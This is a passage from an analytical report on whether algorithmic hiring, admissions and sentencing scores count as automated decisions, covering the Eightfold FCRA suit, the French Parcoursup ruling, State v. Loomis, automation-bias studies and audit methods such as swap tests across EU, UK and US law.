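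The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines a consumer report partly by its purpose. The report must contain information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and somebody must use it, or expect to use it, "in whole or in part" as a factor in deciding on matters such as employment. A score that a manager considers alongside a CV could therefore qualify. This threshold is much lower than the one in SCHUFA, where the score must play a determining role, or the one in California, where the technology must substantially replace human judgement.

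If the theory succeeds, applicant 212 would gain rights before the rejection as well as after it. Before obtaining a report, the employer would have to disclose in a separate document that it wanted one and get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant could also ask Eightfold for the information it held and its sources, and Eightfold would have to investigate any disputed fact. In Colorado, by contrast, an employer can explain the software's role up to 30 days after the rejection.

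Under those duties, an employer that rejected 380 people because of their scores would first have to send 380 reports and leave time for replies, which would make fast rejections difficult. Kistler and Bhaumik also describe a lower ranking as an adverse action that requires advance notice. Taken literally, this would require the employer to notify nearly everyone before the ranking took effect, so a court may be more willing to apply the duty to the rejection than to the ranking.

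In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also says it works with data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold draws on LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources, and keeps applicants' data to evaluate other people.

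Much depends on which account is right, because a company that gathers information about people from many places and sells assessments of them looks like a credit agency, while a program that scores only the CVs an employer has received looks more like office software. The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supports their distinction, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. By April 2026, when Akin Gump published *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the case had moved from a California state court to the federal court, which had not yet ruled on Eightfold's motion.

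Even if the plaintiffs won on every claim, an employer that built its own ranking software and used only its own application forms would probably not be buying a consumer report, so its applicants would gain none of these rights.

### France's university admissions committees

French students apply to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. A committee for each course examines the applications. It may first use a local algorithm, such as a weighted average of school grades, to rank candidates provisionally. The committee can change this ranking before the head of the institution settles the final one. The platform then makes offers, moving down the list as candidates decline. A low rank is less final than in the hiring example, because someone ranked 212th for a course with 100 places may still get an offer.

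UNEF, a students' union, asked the University of the Antilles for its local admissions algorithm and the source code. French law generally requires public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms in decisions about individuals, including decisions that a person completes. But Parliament had exempted admissions committees to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Candidates could ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for a decision about them, but outsiders such as the union could get nothing. The union challenged the exemption before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution.

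In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the French Constitutional Council found that the university admissions procedure wasn't fully automated. Institutions didn't have to use an algorithm, and if they did, they couldn't base a decision on it alone. The law required the committee, and then the head of the institution, to assess the merits of each application.

In reviewing the statute, the Council based this reasoning on what the law required committees to do. It made no finding about how any committee had worked. For a course with 5,000 applicants, spending three minutes on each application would take 250 hours, so a committee might well study only the candidates near the cutoff and accept the provisional order for the rest. The ruling gives such a committee little support, because the Council described a process in which somebody assesses every application.

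The Council still limited the secrecy. It derived a right of access to public documents from the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. Secrecy could protect the committees while they worked, but withholding information from outsiders after admissions had finished restricted this right too much. The Council therefore upheld the exception only on condition that each institution afterwards publish its criteria and the extent to which it had used algorithms to examine applications, while respecting candidates' privacy.

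A university could apparently meet the condition by explaining that software had produced a provisional ranking from grades, which the committee then reviewed. The condition doesn't require the university to disclose source code or a candidate's individual rank. Reporting how many candidates the committee had moved, and by how many places, would be more informative. For example, readers could judge the human contribution if they knew that the committee had moved 3 out of 5,000 candidates.

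### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

*State v. Loomis* concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two charges connected with it. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included bar charts from COMPAS that showed a high risk in all three categories it measured. The judge mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sent him to prison.

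Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The company that owned COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how the tool weighed the facts about him. He also argued that a sentence should be individual, but the tool predicted the behaviour of groups. His third objection was that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in July 2016. It noted that he could check many of the underlying answers, and that the judge had other information and could disagree with the score.

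The court nevertheless restricted how judges may use COMPAS. The score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not as the determinative factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores has to warn that:

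- the company won't disclose how it calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether such tools rate minority offenders as riskier than they are;
- the tool compares people with a national sample and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

These limits leave judges little room to use the score. Deciding that someone can't live safely in the community often means sending them to prison, so a score that influences the first decision will also influence the second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a judge had considered the score or relied on it. The sentencing judge later said that Loomis would have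 received the same sentence without the score, but nobody could test that.

### Whether a warning removes a score's effect

A judge who is warned to be careful with the score has still seen it. After reading "high risk", the judge may look harder for facts that confirm it and then sincerely describe those facts as independent reasons. The earlier evidence on reviewers supports this concern. In the American hiring experiment, people who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it to some extent. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors in an experiment with students, but in a later study of professional aircrews, neither training nor prompts to check the automation had any effect.

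Later research suggests that risk scores do affect judges' sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. The tool led to longer sentences for offenders with higher scores and shorter sentences for those with lower scores. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and the researchers found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

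The same score can also lead judges to treat people differently. In a 2020 study, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges descriptions of fictional offenders. Information about risk made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent offender, but more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. A general warning about the tool may not prevent this, because the problem comes partly from how judges interpret the result.

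Defenders of *Loomis* can reply that judges do depart from scores. In Virginia, judges systematically gave younger offenders lighter sentences than the tool's predictions suggested. Stevenson and Doleac connect this with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. A tool that predicts reoffending doesn't measure how much someone deserves blame, so a judge can be right to depart from it. The Kentucky judges who gradually returned to their old habits also hadn't let software decide for them.

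But a judge who often departs from a score may still be influenced by it. Suppose a judge would imprison 50 of 100 offenders without seeing a score. If the tool labels all 100 high-risk and the judge then imprisons 60, the judge has gone against the label in 40 cases but has still imprisoned 10 more people because of the score. To detect this effect, researchers need to know how similar judges sentence without scores.

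Overriding a tool doesn't always improve the decision either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the tool, 90% of them did worse than the tool would have, and most of those overrides were no better than random. All the judges had real power over the result, but only the other 10% used it to beat the tool.

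None of these studies tested Wisconsin's warnings, but they weaken the assumption that a risk score stops influencing a sentence once the judge can give other reasons for the sentence. They are also evidence against the claim that American judges generally accept risk scores without question.

### Formal power and actual contribution

The courts' two questions overlap more than the outcomes suggest. The French ruling relied on the committee's legal duty to assess each application, but it also made institutions disclose how far they had used algorithms. *Loomis* relied on the judge's discretion, but it also barred determinative scores, which limits how much the tool may contribute. That limit is hard to check because the main evidence of the tool's contribution is the judge's own explanation. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court wanted more than the company's own description of its human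 review.

A test based on who holds formal power gives an answer that people can know before a decision, keeps somebody responsible for that decision, and doesn't require a court to reconstruct a manager's reasoning. But an organisation can satisfy it by giving a reviewer authority that the reviewer never uses. A test based on the software's contribution is harder to evade, though it needs records or statistics, and after more than three years the court in *Mobley* has not reached the question of whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

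The outcome for the applicant in 15th place can depend on which question the court asks. A manager read their file and was free to invite them, so a court that looks at the manager's formal power would probably treat the rejection as a human decision. A court that follows Lin's reasoning could still ask whether a biased score had put the applicant behind others in an unequal competition.

The rejection of applicant 212 is harder to defend, even under the two rulings that favoured human control. The judge who sentenced Loomis knew his record and had to give reasons for the sentence. French law required a committee to assess every candidate's merits. The manager had similar formal power and could have scrolled down to applicant 212, but never considered the application and has no independent reason for rejecting it.

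## Ways to make the human choice real and to prove it

An employer can make a manager's choice more independent by hiding the ranking until the manager has judged each file. It can find out how much the ranking still affects the choice by sometimes changing the order. In the hiring example, both methods help with the 20 shortlisted applicants, but the other 380 gain nothing unless somebody sees their files.

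Employers' own assurances are weak evidence of meaningful human review. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. A manager who looks at each low-scoring candidate for two seconds could truthfully say that they check.

### Judging a file before seeing its rank

In one procedure, the manager opens a file without seeing its score or rank and records a provisional mark. The screen then shows the software's score, and the manager can change the mark. The system keeps both the provisional and the final mark. Recording the marks might add 20 minutes to the hour it takes to read 20 files.

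In an early experiment on this idea, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pictures of meals and asked them to improve each meal by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think when they decide. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong.

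| What participants saw | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, cognitive forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the suggestion. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, it made no significant difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. Those with it probably rejected some good suggestions too. The three forcing designs performed about equally, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

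Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted and liked their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer that lets managers choose the screen they prefer may end up with the less effective one.

Newer research supports showing people human-written material before AI output. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it first, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. A score may similarly influence a manager less if they read the CV first, though rating a product is a much smaller decision than rejecting an applicant.

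Deciding first doesn't make anyone immune to the advice that follows. Researchers measure its pull with the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) / (software's mark − first mark)**

If a manager gives an applicant 50, sees that the software gave 80 and settles on 65, the manager has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the software's score, a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made estimates alone and then with AI advice, and their average weight was 0.51.

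An employer that records both marks can calculate this figure for each manager. A high weight could still be sensible if the software is usually right. The first mark isn't fully independent, because the manager knows that everyone on the shortlist outscored 380 other people.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the shortlist

The employer can instead hide the scores and show the 20 files in random order. Sühr and colleagues included a random order in their experiment with TaskRabbit candidates. Three of the ten candidates in each list were women, and the platform had ranked most of them in the bottom half.

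| Job | Women among first picks: platform's order | Women among first picks: random order | Women among all four picks: platform's order | Women among all four picks: random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving house | 10.3% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 31.3% |

Shuffling the candidates more than doubled women's share of first picks for moving jobs but changed the four-person selections much less. The researchers had told everyone that an algorithm ranked the candidates, so participants who saw the random order may still have trusted it. A manager who knows that the order is random has no such reason to favour the top names.

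The manager may still favour applicants near the top of a shuffled list out of habit or tiredness. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that users of two research tools still preferred some positions when the recommendations were randomly shuffled. Shuffling therefore spreads the position effect among applicants rather than removing it. Someone still comes 18th, but no longer because of a low score. If two managers review the shortlist in different random orders, the same person is unlikely to come near the bottom both times.

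When the software ranks well, shuffling removes useful information, and the manager can't save time by starting with the strongest candidates. It also doesn't change which 20 people the software selected.

### Adding applicants from below the cut-off

An employer could draw five of the 380 low-ranked applicants at random and mix them, unmarked, into the shortlist to find out whom the software leaves out. The manager would read 25 files instead of 20, which takes another 15 minutes. Applicant 212 has a 1.3% chance of being one of the five, so the measure does little for any particular person.

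Adding applicants the ranking left out is more useful as a check on the ranking. Suppose the employer adds 250 such applicants across 50 vacancies and asks managers whether each one deserves an interview, regardless of how many places are free. If managers say yes to 25 of them, the ranking is leaving out about 38 suitable people per vacancy. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 24 and 52. If they say yes to none, it is probably below five.

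Random additions can also correct software that learns from managers' past choices. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes the problem at Thumbtack, a website where customers find plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Someone who always appears first gets more contacts than an equally good person in 15th place. If the software treats contacts as a sign of quality, it will keep both in those places. Hiring software that learns from invitations has the same weakness and gets no information about people whom managers never see.

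If the ranking is good, most applicants added to the shortlist at random may be unsuitable. In the digital library study, users of one tool clicked on 0.012% of randomly chosen recommendations, compared with 0.130% of ranked ones. The gap should be smaller for job applicants, since they chose to apply. But even if the programme succeeds, nobody considers 375 of the applicants for each vacancy.

### Asking for reasons and limiting speed

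An employer can require a written reason for every decision, not only for overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no longer easier than overriding it. The manager would then explain why the applicant ranked 2nd gets an interview, as well as why the one ranked 15th does.

If giving a reason takes a minute, a manager needs 20 minutes for 20 applicants and nearly seven hours for all 400. The benefit is uncertain. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in an experiment that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on automation bias. A manager can also choose first and think of a reason later, or copy the software's explanation.

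A reason such as "strong candidate, good fit" could describe anyone on the shortlist. To test whether the manager's reasons are specific, the employer could remove the names and ask a colleague to match each reason to a candidate's file. If the colleague can't do it, the reasons are poor evidence that the manager considered anybody's case. A successful match shows that the manager knew what was in the file, but not that the manager based the choice on it.

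A limit on files per hour addresses time pressure, though it can't ensure that the manager uses the extra time. At 20 files an hour, the manager has three minutes for each, so all 400 take 20 hours. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that experts leaned more heavily on the AI's advice under time pressure. The 30-second wait in the food experiment suggests that a delay can help when people have something to think about.

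### What ordinary records reveal

Most of the evidence about a manager's influence comes from data that recruitment software can already record. Here are invented records for one employer's last 50 vacancies, each with 400 applicants and five interviews.

| Rank | Applicants | Share of files opened | Median time per opened file | Invited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 250 | 100% | 3 min 10 s | 150 (60%) |
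| 6–10 | 250 | 96% | 2 min 20 s | 62 (25%) |
| 11–20 | 500 | 70% | 50 s | 38 (8%) |
| 21–400 | 19,000 | 0.2% | 40 s | 0 |

The share of files opened is the most useful figure for judging which applicants a person could have considered. Managers opened 840 of the 1,000 shortlisted files, which were those ranked in the top 20, and 38 of the 19,000 ranked lower. They may not have read every file they opened.

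The time a manager spends on each file helps to identify careless reviews, but it can't prove that a review was careful, since some files need much less time than others. Managers may also spend less time on later files because they are tired, because they have already found five people or because the applicants are weaker.

For a ranked list, the nearest thing to an override rate is the share of applicants invited at each rank. These managers gave 100 of the 250 interviews to people outside the top five, so they didn't simply accept the software's first choices. But an applicant in the top five was about eight times as likely to get an interview as one in the bottom half of the shortlist, and we can't tell from the records whether this was because the software ranked applicants well or because the managers deferred to its order, since both would produce the same figures.

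### A swap test

In a swap test, the employer shows some applicants at a different rank from the one the software gave them and compares the results. Suppose an employer has 200 vacancies. For a random half, managers see the normal order. For the other half, the applicants ranked 3rd and 18th swap places, while the files and everyone else's rank stay the same.

The table gives invented invitation rates.

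| Applicant | Shown at rank 3 | Shown at rank 18 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software's 3rd choice | 34% | 8% | 21% |
| Software's 18th choice | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| Average | 30% | 6% | |

The bottom row compares equally qualified groups of applicants, because each displayed rank has the same mix of people originally ranked third and eighteenth. Managers chose 30% of those shown at rank 3 and 6% of those shown at rank 18, so position accounts for 24 percentage points. The right-hand column shows that the applicants' qualities account for 6 points. Without the swaps, the employer would have seen only the 34% and the 4%, a gap of 30 points, and couldn't have known how much of it came from position.

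With 100 vacancies in each half, the true position effect could be anywhere between about 17 and 31 points, allowing for chance. With ten in each half, the range would be roughly 1 to 47 points, too wide to be much use. An employer that hires rarely would have to pool its results with those of other employers, perhaps through the software vendor.

Thumbtack has run a test like this on real customers. It left the ranking unchanged in half of all searches. In the other half, it chose one of 11 pairs of positions at random and swapped the two professionals in them. Ten of the pairs were adjacent positions, from 1st and 2nd down to 10th and 11th, and the last was 11th and 19th. The calculation above follows the method Demsyn-Jones describes.

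The company found a large position effect that fell steeply over the first few places and was nearly flat between 11th and 19th. Its earlier estimates from ordinary records had exaggerated the effect because the best professionals were usually at the top. The share of visitors who contacted anyone was about 0.5% lower in the half with swaps, which could be due to chance.

Thumbtack mostly swapped adjacent results because a full shuffle would have made the list visibly worse, and customers who noticed might have stopped trusting the order. The test would then have measured how people use a bad list. Employers who warn managers about swaps face the same problem, since the warning may make managers read more carefully than usual.

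Swapping the candidates in 3rd and 18th place is also harder on them than swapping adjacent candidates. In the example, when the employer moves down the candidate the software ranked third, that person's chance of an interview falls by 26 percentage points. To avoid this, the employer can have two managers review the same shortlist in different orders and compare notes before inviting anyone, which takes an extra hour of reading. Another option is to use files from closed vacancies, although managers may take less care when no job is at stake.

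A swap test measures only average effects, so it can't show whether a better position would have got the applicant in 15th place an interview. A small position effect also doesn't prove that managers choose well, because they might ignore the order and follow their own prejudices. And if all the swaps take place within the top 20, the test doesn't measure the largest position effect in the process, the one at the cut-off.

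### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

All these measures assume that people can oversee software if their employer arranges the work properly. Green (2021), in a paper on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argues that this assumption is usually wrong. People follow bad advice, and when they override the software they often make the result worse.

Green also argues that requiring human review does harm as well as failing to help. The requirement makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, so an agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool hurts somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. In hiring, a vendor could say that managers make the final decision, and the employer could blame a manager who had an hour to review 400 files.

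Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first step. In the food experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants who used it did worse than people with no AI, even after the researchers had redesigned the screen to make them think. But the child protection staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow scores when a fault had made them wrong. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to distrust untested oversight than to conclude that oversight can't work.

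Green's remedy also depends on testing. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A private employer has no obvious equivalent of this public review and approval, but it can still justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its oversight works.

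### Testing the person and the software together

Critics of Green's pessimism can reply that experiments should determine whether oversight works. Researchers can compare decisions made by people alone, by software alone and by both together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that hiring experiments also check whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups or kinds of job, since good average results could hide such differences.

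A test of this kind can produce evidence that oversight works. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined a tool that helps reviewers check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. People working alone were less accurate than the tool on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

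A trial can also show that a tool doesn't improve decisions. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomly determined whether a judge received recommendations from a risk tool. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, most judges did worse than their tool when they overrode it. A court can't tell from either result how its own judges and software will perform.

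Even a finding that oversight causes no harm needs careful interpretation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges largely ignore a tool, its mistakes do little damage, but there is also little reason to buy it.

Hiring is harder to test than legal paperwork because employers rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that scores recorded job interviews, and identifies the main risk as rating people below their real suitability. The outcomes it tracks are the time taken to hire and the later performance of those hired, neither of which would reveal a good applicant whom the software had wrongly rejected. Randomly added applicants would help if the employer hired some of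 them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to enforce the EU AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training and knows about automation bias. An employer can complete it with little effort and still not know whether its managers catch any errors. An experiment can measure this by having reviewers monitor the system and counting how many faulty outputs they detect and correct.

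Experiments need specialist staff, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. It is unclear how often an employer should repeat them when the software or the managers change. Some requirements have no agreed right answer, since definitions of fairness can conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For a ranked shortlist, the employer could settle the easy cases by checking which files managers opened, and use a swap test only for managers who read the files but nearly always choose from the top.

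This division of work would suit small employers, but it only partly answers Green, who would require evidence before anyone uses the tool. If the checklist comes first, an employer could reject thousands of people before discovering that its managers don't catch mistakes.

Better hires don't prove that a person was involved in each decision. In two recruitment experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. This supports using the reports, at least for junior technical jobs where CVs reveal little. But an employer could get the same improvement even if nobody read the bottom 380 names in the ranking.

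## Eight shortlists put to the tests

The five legal tests mostly agree that a rejection is automated if software scored the applicant and nobody opened their file. They disagree more when a manager reads every file but can see the ranking, when software enforces a fixed rule, or when the people left out never applied. Eight variants of the 400-applicant example show where the tests disagree.

The EU test depends on how strongly the employer draws on the software's output. The UK and Californian tests depend on whether a person was genuinely involved, and the Colorado and New York City tests depend on how much the output counted in the decision.

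The table shows the result for someone like applicant 212. "Yes" means that the rejection counts as automated in the EU or UK, or that the American law covers it. "Text" marks a result that follows from a statute, a rule, a ruling or a regulator's published example with much the same facts. The other results are inferences.

| Variant | EU | UK | California | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
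| 1. Manager reads every file and sees the rank | Probably no (inference) | No (text) | No (text) | Presumed yes, but employer can rebut (text) | Only if the rank has the most weight (text) |
| 2. Manager opens the first 20 and rejects the rest with one click | Probably yes (inference) | Yes (text) | Yes (inference) | Yes (text) | Yes (text) |
| 3. Software rejects anyone without a required licence | Unclear (inference) | No (text) | Unclear (inference) | Unclear (inference) | No (text) |
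| 4. Manager marks everyone first and the rank breaks ties | No, but ties unclear (inference) | No, unless software alone breaks the tie (text) | No, unless software alone breaks the tie (inference) | Employer can rebut, except for ties (inference) | Probably no (inference) |
| 5. Software returns its best 20 in no order | Probably yes (inference) | Yes (text) | Yes (inference) | Yes (text) | Yes (text) |
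| 6. Manager reads in rank order and stops when the places are full | Probably yes (inference) | Yes (text) | Probably yes (inference) | Yes (inference) | Probably yes (inference) |
| 7. Software suggests one name and the manager leaves the other files unopened | Probably yes (inference) | Yes (inference) | Yes (inference) | Yes (inference) | Yes (inference) |
| 8. AI agent finds ten people and drops others who never applied | Unclear (inference) | Unclear (inference) | Unclear (inference) | Unclear (inference) | No (text) |

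The UK results marked "text" rest on ICO examples, which show how the regulator reads the law but don't bind a court. The whole EU column is inference because the Court of Justice has ruled on credit scores but not on shortlists. Regulators may soon say more. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 joint enforcement action, with a focus on candidate screening tools. National authorities can decide whether to take part.

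### When a manager reads all 400 files

In Britain, reading every application is enough if the manager really weighs each case, like the recruiter in the ICO's example.

Colorado's presumption of influence applies unless the employer can rebut it. Employers there must also keep their compliance records for at least three years. An employer that uses the same process in Leeds and Denver could therefore owe its British applicants none of the safeguards for automated decisions, while in Denver it would rely on notes about 400 applications to rebut the presumption.

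For the Denver office, Colorado's notice to applicants has to come before the employer uses the software, when nobody can know whether the manager's notes will be good enough. A careful employer would give the notice anyway. This takes little effort, since the Act accepts a prominent public notice close to the place where people apply.

In the EU, it helps the employer if the manager reads every file, but that may not be enough. If the manager reads 400 files for each of 50 vacancies and invites the software's top five every time, a court could still find that the employer draws strongly on the ranking. The 2025 Austrian judgment on the AMS algorithm supports the opposite finding when managers are free to depart from a score and have reasons of their own.

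The employer is in a stronger position if the manager marks everyone before seeing the ranking, but how much the software then decides depends on the marking scale. Suppose there are five interviews and the ranking is used only to break ties. If the manager marks out of 100, three applicants might come out clearly ahead and four might tie for the last two interviews, so the ranking rejects two people. If the manager marks out of five, 40 applicants might get the top mark. The ranking then fills all five interviews and rejects 35 people whom the manager rated just as highly as those invited, so a tie-break can unintentionally become the main selection.

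The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* says that when several candidates have similar qualifications and experience, a person should decide whom to interview, though that person may consider the software's recommendation. This shortlist meets that condition if a manager goes back to the four tied files with the ranking at hand, but not if the software fills the last two places by itself.

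The American laws could treat the 35 differently. The ranking clearly affected their outcome, so Colorado's Act should cover them. In New York City, the employer can argue that the manager's mark had far more weight than the rank, since only applicants with a top mark reached the tie. Applicant 212, with a mark of two out of five, was rejected on the manager's judgement alone, and the dated marks are good evidence of that in any of the five jurisdictions.

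### A rule that people set

In the simplest version of the licence rule, the application form asks whether the applicant holds the licence, and the software rejects everyone who answers no. The ICO doesn't count this as an automated decision. New York City's law excludes it for a different reason. The law covers only tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and a yes/no question uses none of these.

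EU law is stricter, because Article 22 applies to automated processing "including profiling", which implies that a decision can be automated without any profiling. The 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities give the example of speeding fines imposed purely on camera evidence, and a speed limit is a fixed rule, like a licence requirement. An employer that may legally hire only licensed staff would have a good argument for one of Article 22's exceptions. Whether the decision counts as automated would still matter to an applicant who ticked the wrong box by mistake and wanted somebody to correct it.

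Colorado excludes narrow procedural tasks that "do not generate a prediction or inference" about a person "or materially influence" a decision. The wording suggests that a tool must meet both conditions. A licence question predicts nothing, but it determines who gets rejected, so it would fail the second condition. It is also unclear whether California's wording covers the licence rule. Nobody reviews the output before the rejection goes out, but the employer can reply that a person had already made the decision by setting the rule.

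It also matters how the software gets the information about the licence. If it has to find the licence in a CV, it may misread an abbreviation or miss a foreign qualification. In the graduate scheme from the older ICO draft, software also removes people who don't meet minimum criteria, yet the ICO treats the result as a solely automated decision. The difference is probably that the graduate software sometimes makes mistakes, so it must be judging something. Software that only checks for a "no" can hardly misjudge the answer. An employer that uses a language model to look for licences in CVs is closer to the graduate scheme and shouldn't rely on the exemption for yes/no questions.

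### The best 20 in no order

One of the ICO's use cases closely resembles the process in which a manager opens the top files and rejects the rest with one click. Software ranks the candidates who pass a minimum score, managers interview the highest-scoring ones, and a manager rejects the others by hand but "does not consider every application". The ICO classes this as automated. Read literally, that classification could cover even the 15 applicants whose files the manager opened and then passed over, but the ICO accepts elsewhere that one recruitment round can contain both automated and non-automated decisions.

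Employers often misjudge whether they are making automated decisions. According to the *Introduction* to its recruitment report, the ICO contacted 37 employers and found that 16 probably were, although most of those it spoke to thought this unlikely. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools, so the share among employers in general could be much lower.

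Removing the ranking to avoid this problem would make no difference to applicant 212. If the software returned its best 20 applicants in alphabetical order, with no scores, managers would never see a ranking. But the software would still have scored all 400 people, and a tenth of a point would still separate the last person on the list from the first one left off. The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score as a decision even though SCHUFA didn't rank loan applicants against each other.

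The published texts also apply to unordered lists. In another example from the ICO's older recruitment draft, a financial firm's software eliminates applications it classes as irrelevant and makes a shortlist for the firm to consider. The firm needs safeguards, including an appeal for people who meet the criteria but don't make the list. The example doesn't specify whether the shortlist is ranked. Colorado's definition of influence lists "constraining" separately from "ranking", so cutting 400 names to 20 counts as influence even if the 20 aren't ranked.

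Removing the order does improve the employer's position on the 20, because managers can't defer to an order they can't see. If the software keeps the hidden ranks on file, the employer could also gain useful evidence by later counting how many of the software's top five the managers invited. A figure above the 1.25 expected by chance would mean that the managers' judgments of merit tend to match the software's ranking, and the employer could rule out the usual suspicion of copying.

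For people just below the cut-off, though, an unordered list may be slightly worse. A manager who sees that the 20th applicant scored 71.3, close behind the 19th, might wonder who came next and ask for more names. A manager who sees only twenty names in alphabetical order can't tell that anyone came close.

### A reading order that stops early

Here the employer sets no cut-off. The manager starts with the highest-ranked file, invites each applicant who seems good enough and stops after five invitations. Whether anyone reads applicant 212's file depends on how strict the manager is. These figures assume that every applicant has the same chance of approval, whatever their rank.

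| Share of files the manager approves | Files read on average | Chance that the manager reaches applicant 212 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 17 | practically 0% |
| 5% | 100 | 2% |
| 2% | 242 | 59% |

If the ranking tends to put better applicants first, the manager stops sooner than this. For most vacancies, then, a ranking that only sets priorities excludes the lower half of the applicants as surely as a fixed limit of 20 names. The cutoff is less predictable, though, and a very strict manager may well read most of the applications.

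The employer can object that the manager's own judgements determined where the reading stopped. This is a fair point about the applicant ranked 18th, who missed out because the manager had already approved five of the first 17. It is weak for the applicant ranked 212th, because a manager who approves 30% of files would still stop long before that rank if they were somewhat stricter.

Regulators have already treated prioritising people as a decision in other settings. For example, the ICO counts it as automated decision-making when hospital software predicts how urgent each patient's case is and triages patients accordingly, without meaningful human involvement. Patients given low priority can still expect to see a doctor, but the lowest-ranked applicants here are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

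In the EU, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) discuss online platforms that use personal data to set the "order or prominence" of what each user sees. The guidelines don't rule out that presenting particular content this way is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where it can have serious consequences for people. They concern platforms and their users, so they support the argument about job applicants only by analogy.

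Colorado excludes "administrative routing" and "workflow management", but only when the process is routine and doesn't materially influence who gets selected. A manager who uses the ranking as a reading order could rely on this exclusion if they always read every file, but not if they stop at the 17th, at least for the people ranked below it.

If the manager read applications in order of arrival and stopped after five, a late applicant would be just as badly off. But the data protection tests probably wouldn't apply, because no software would have evaluated anyone.

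### One suggested name with every file open

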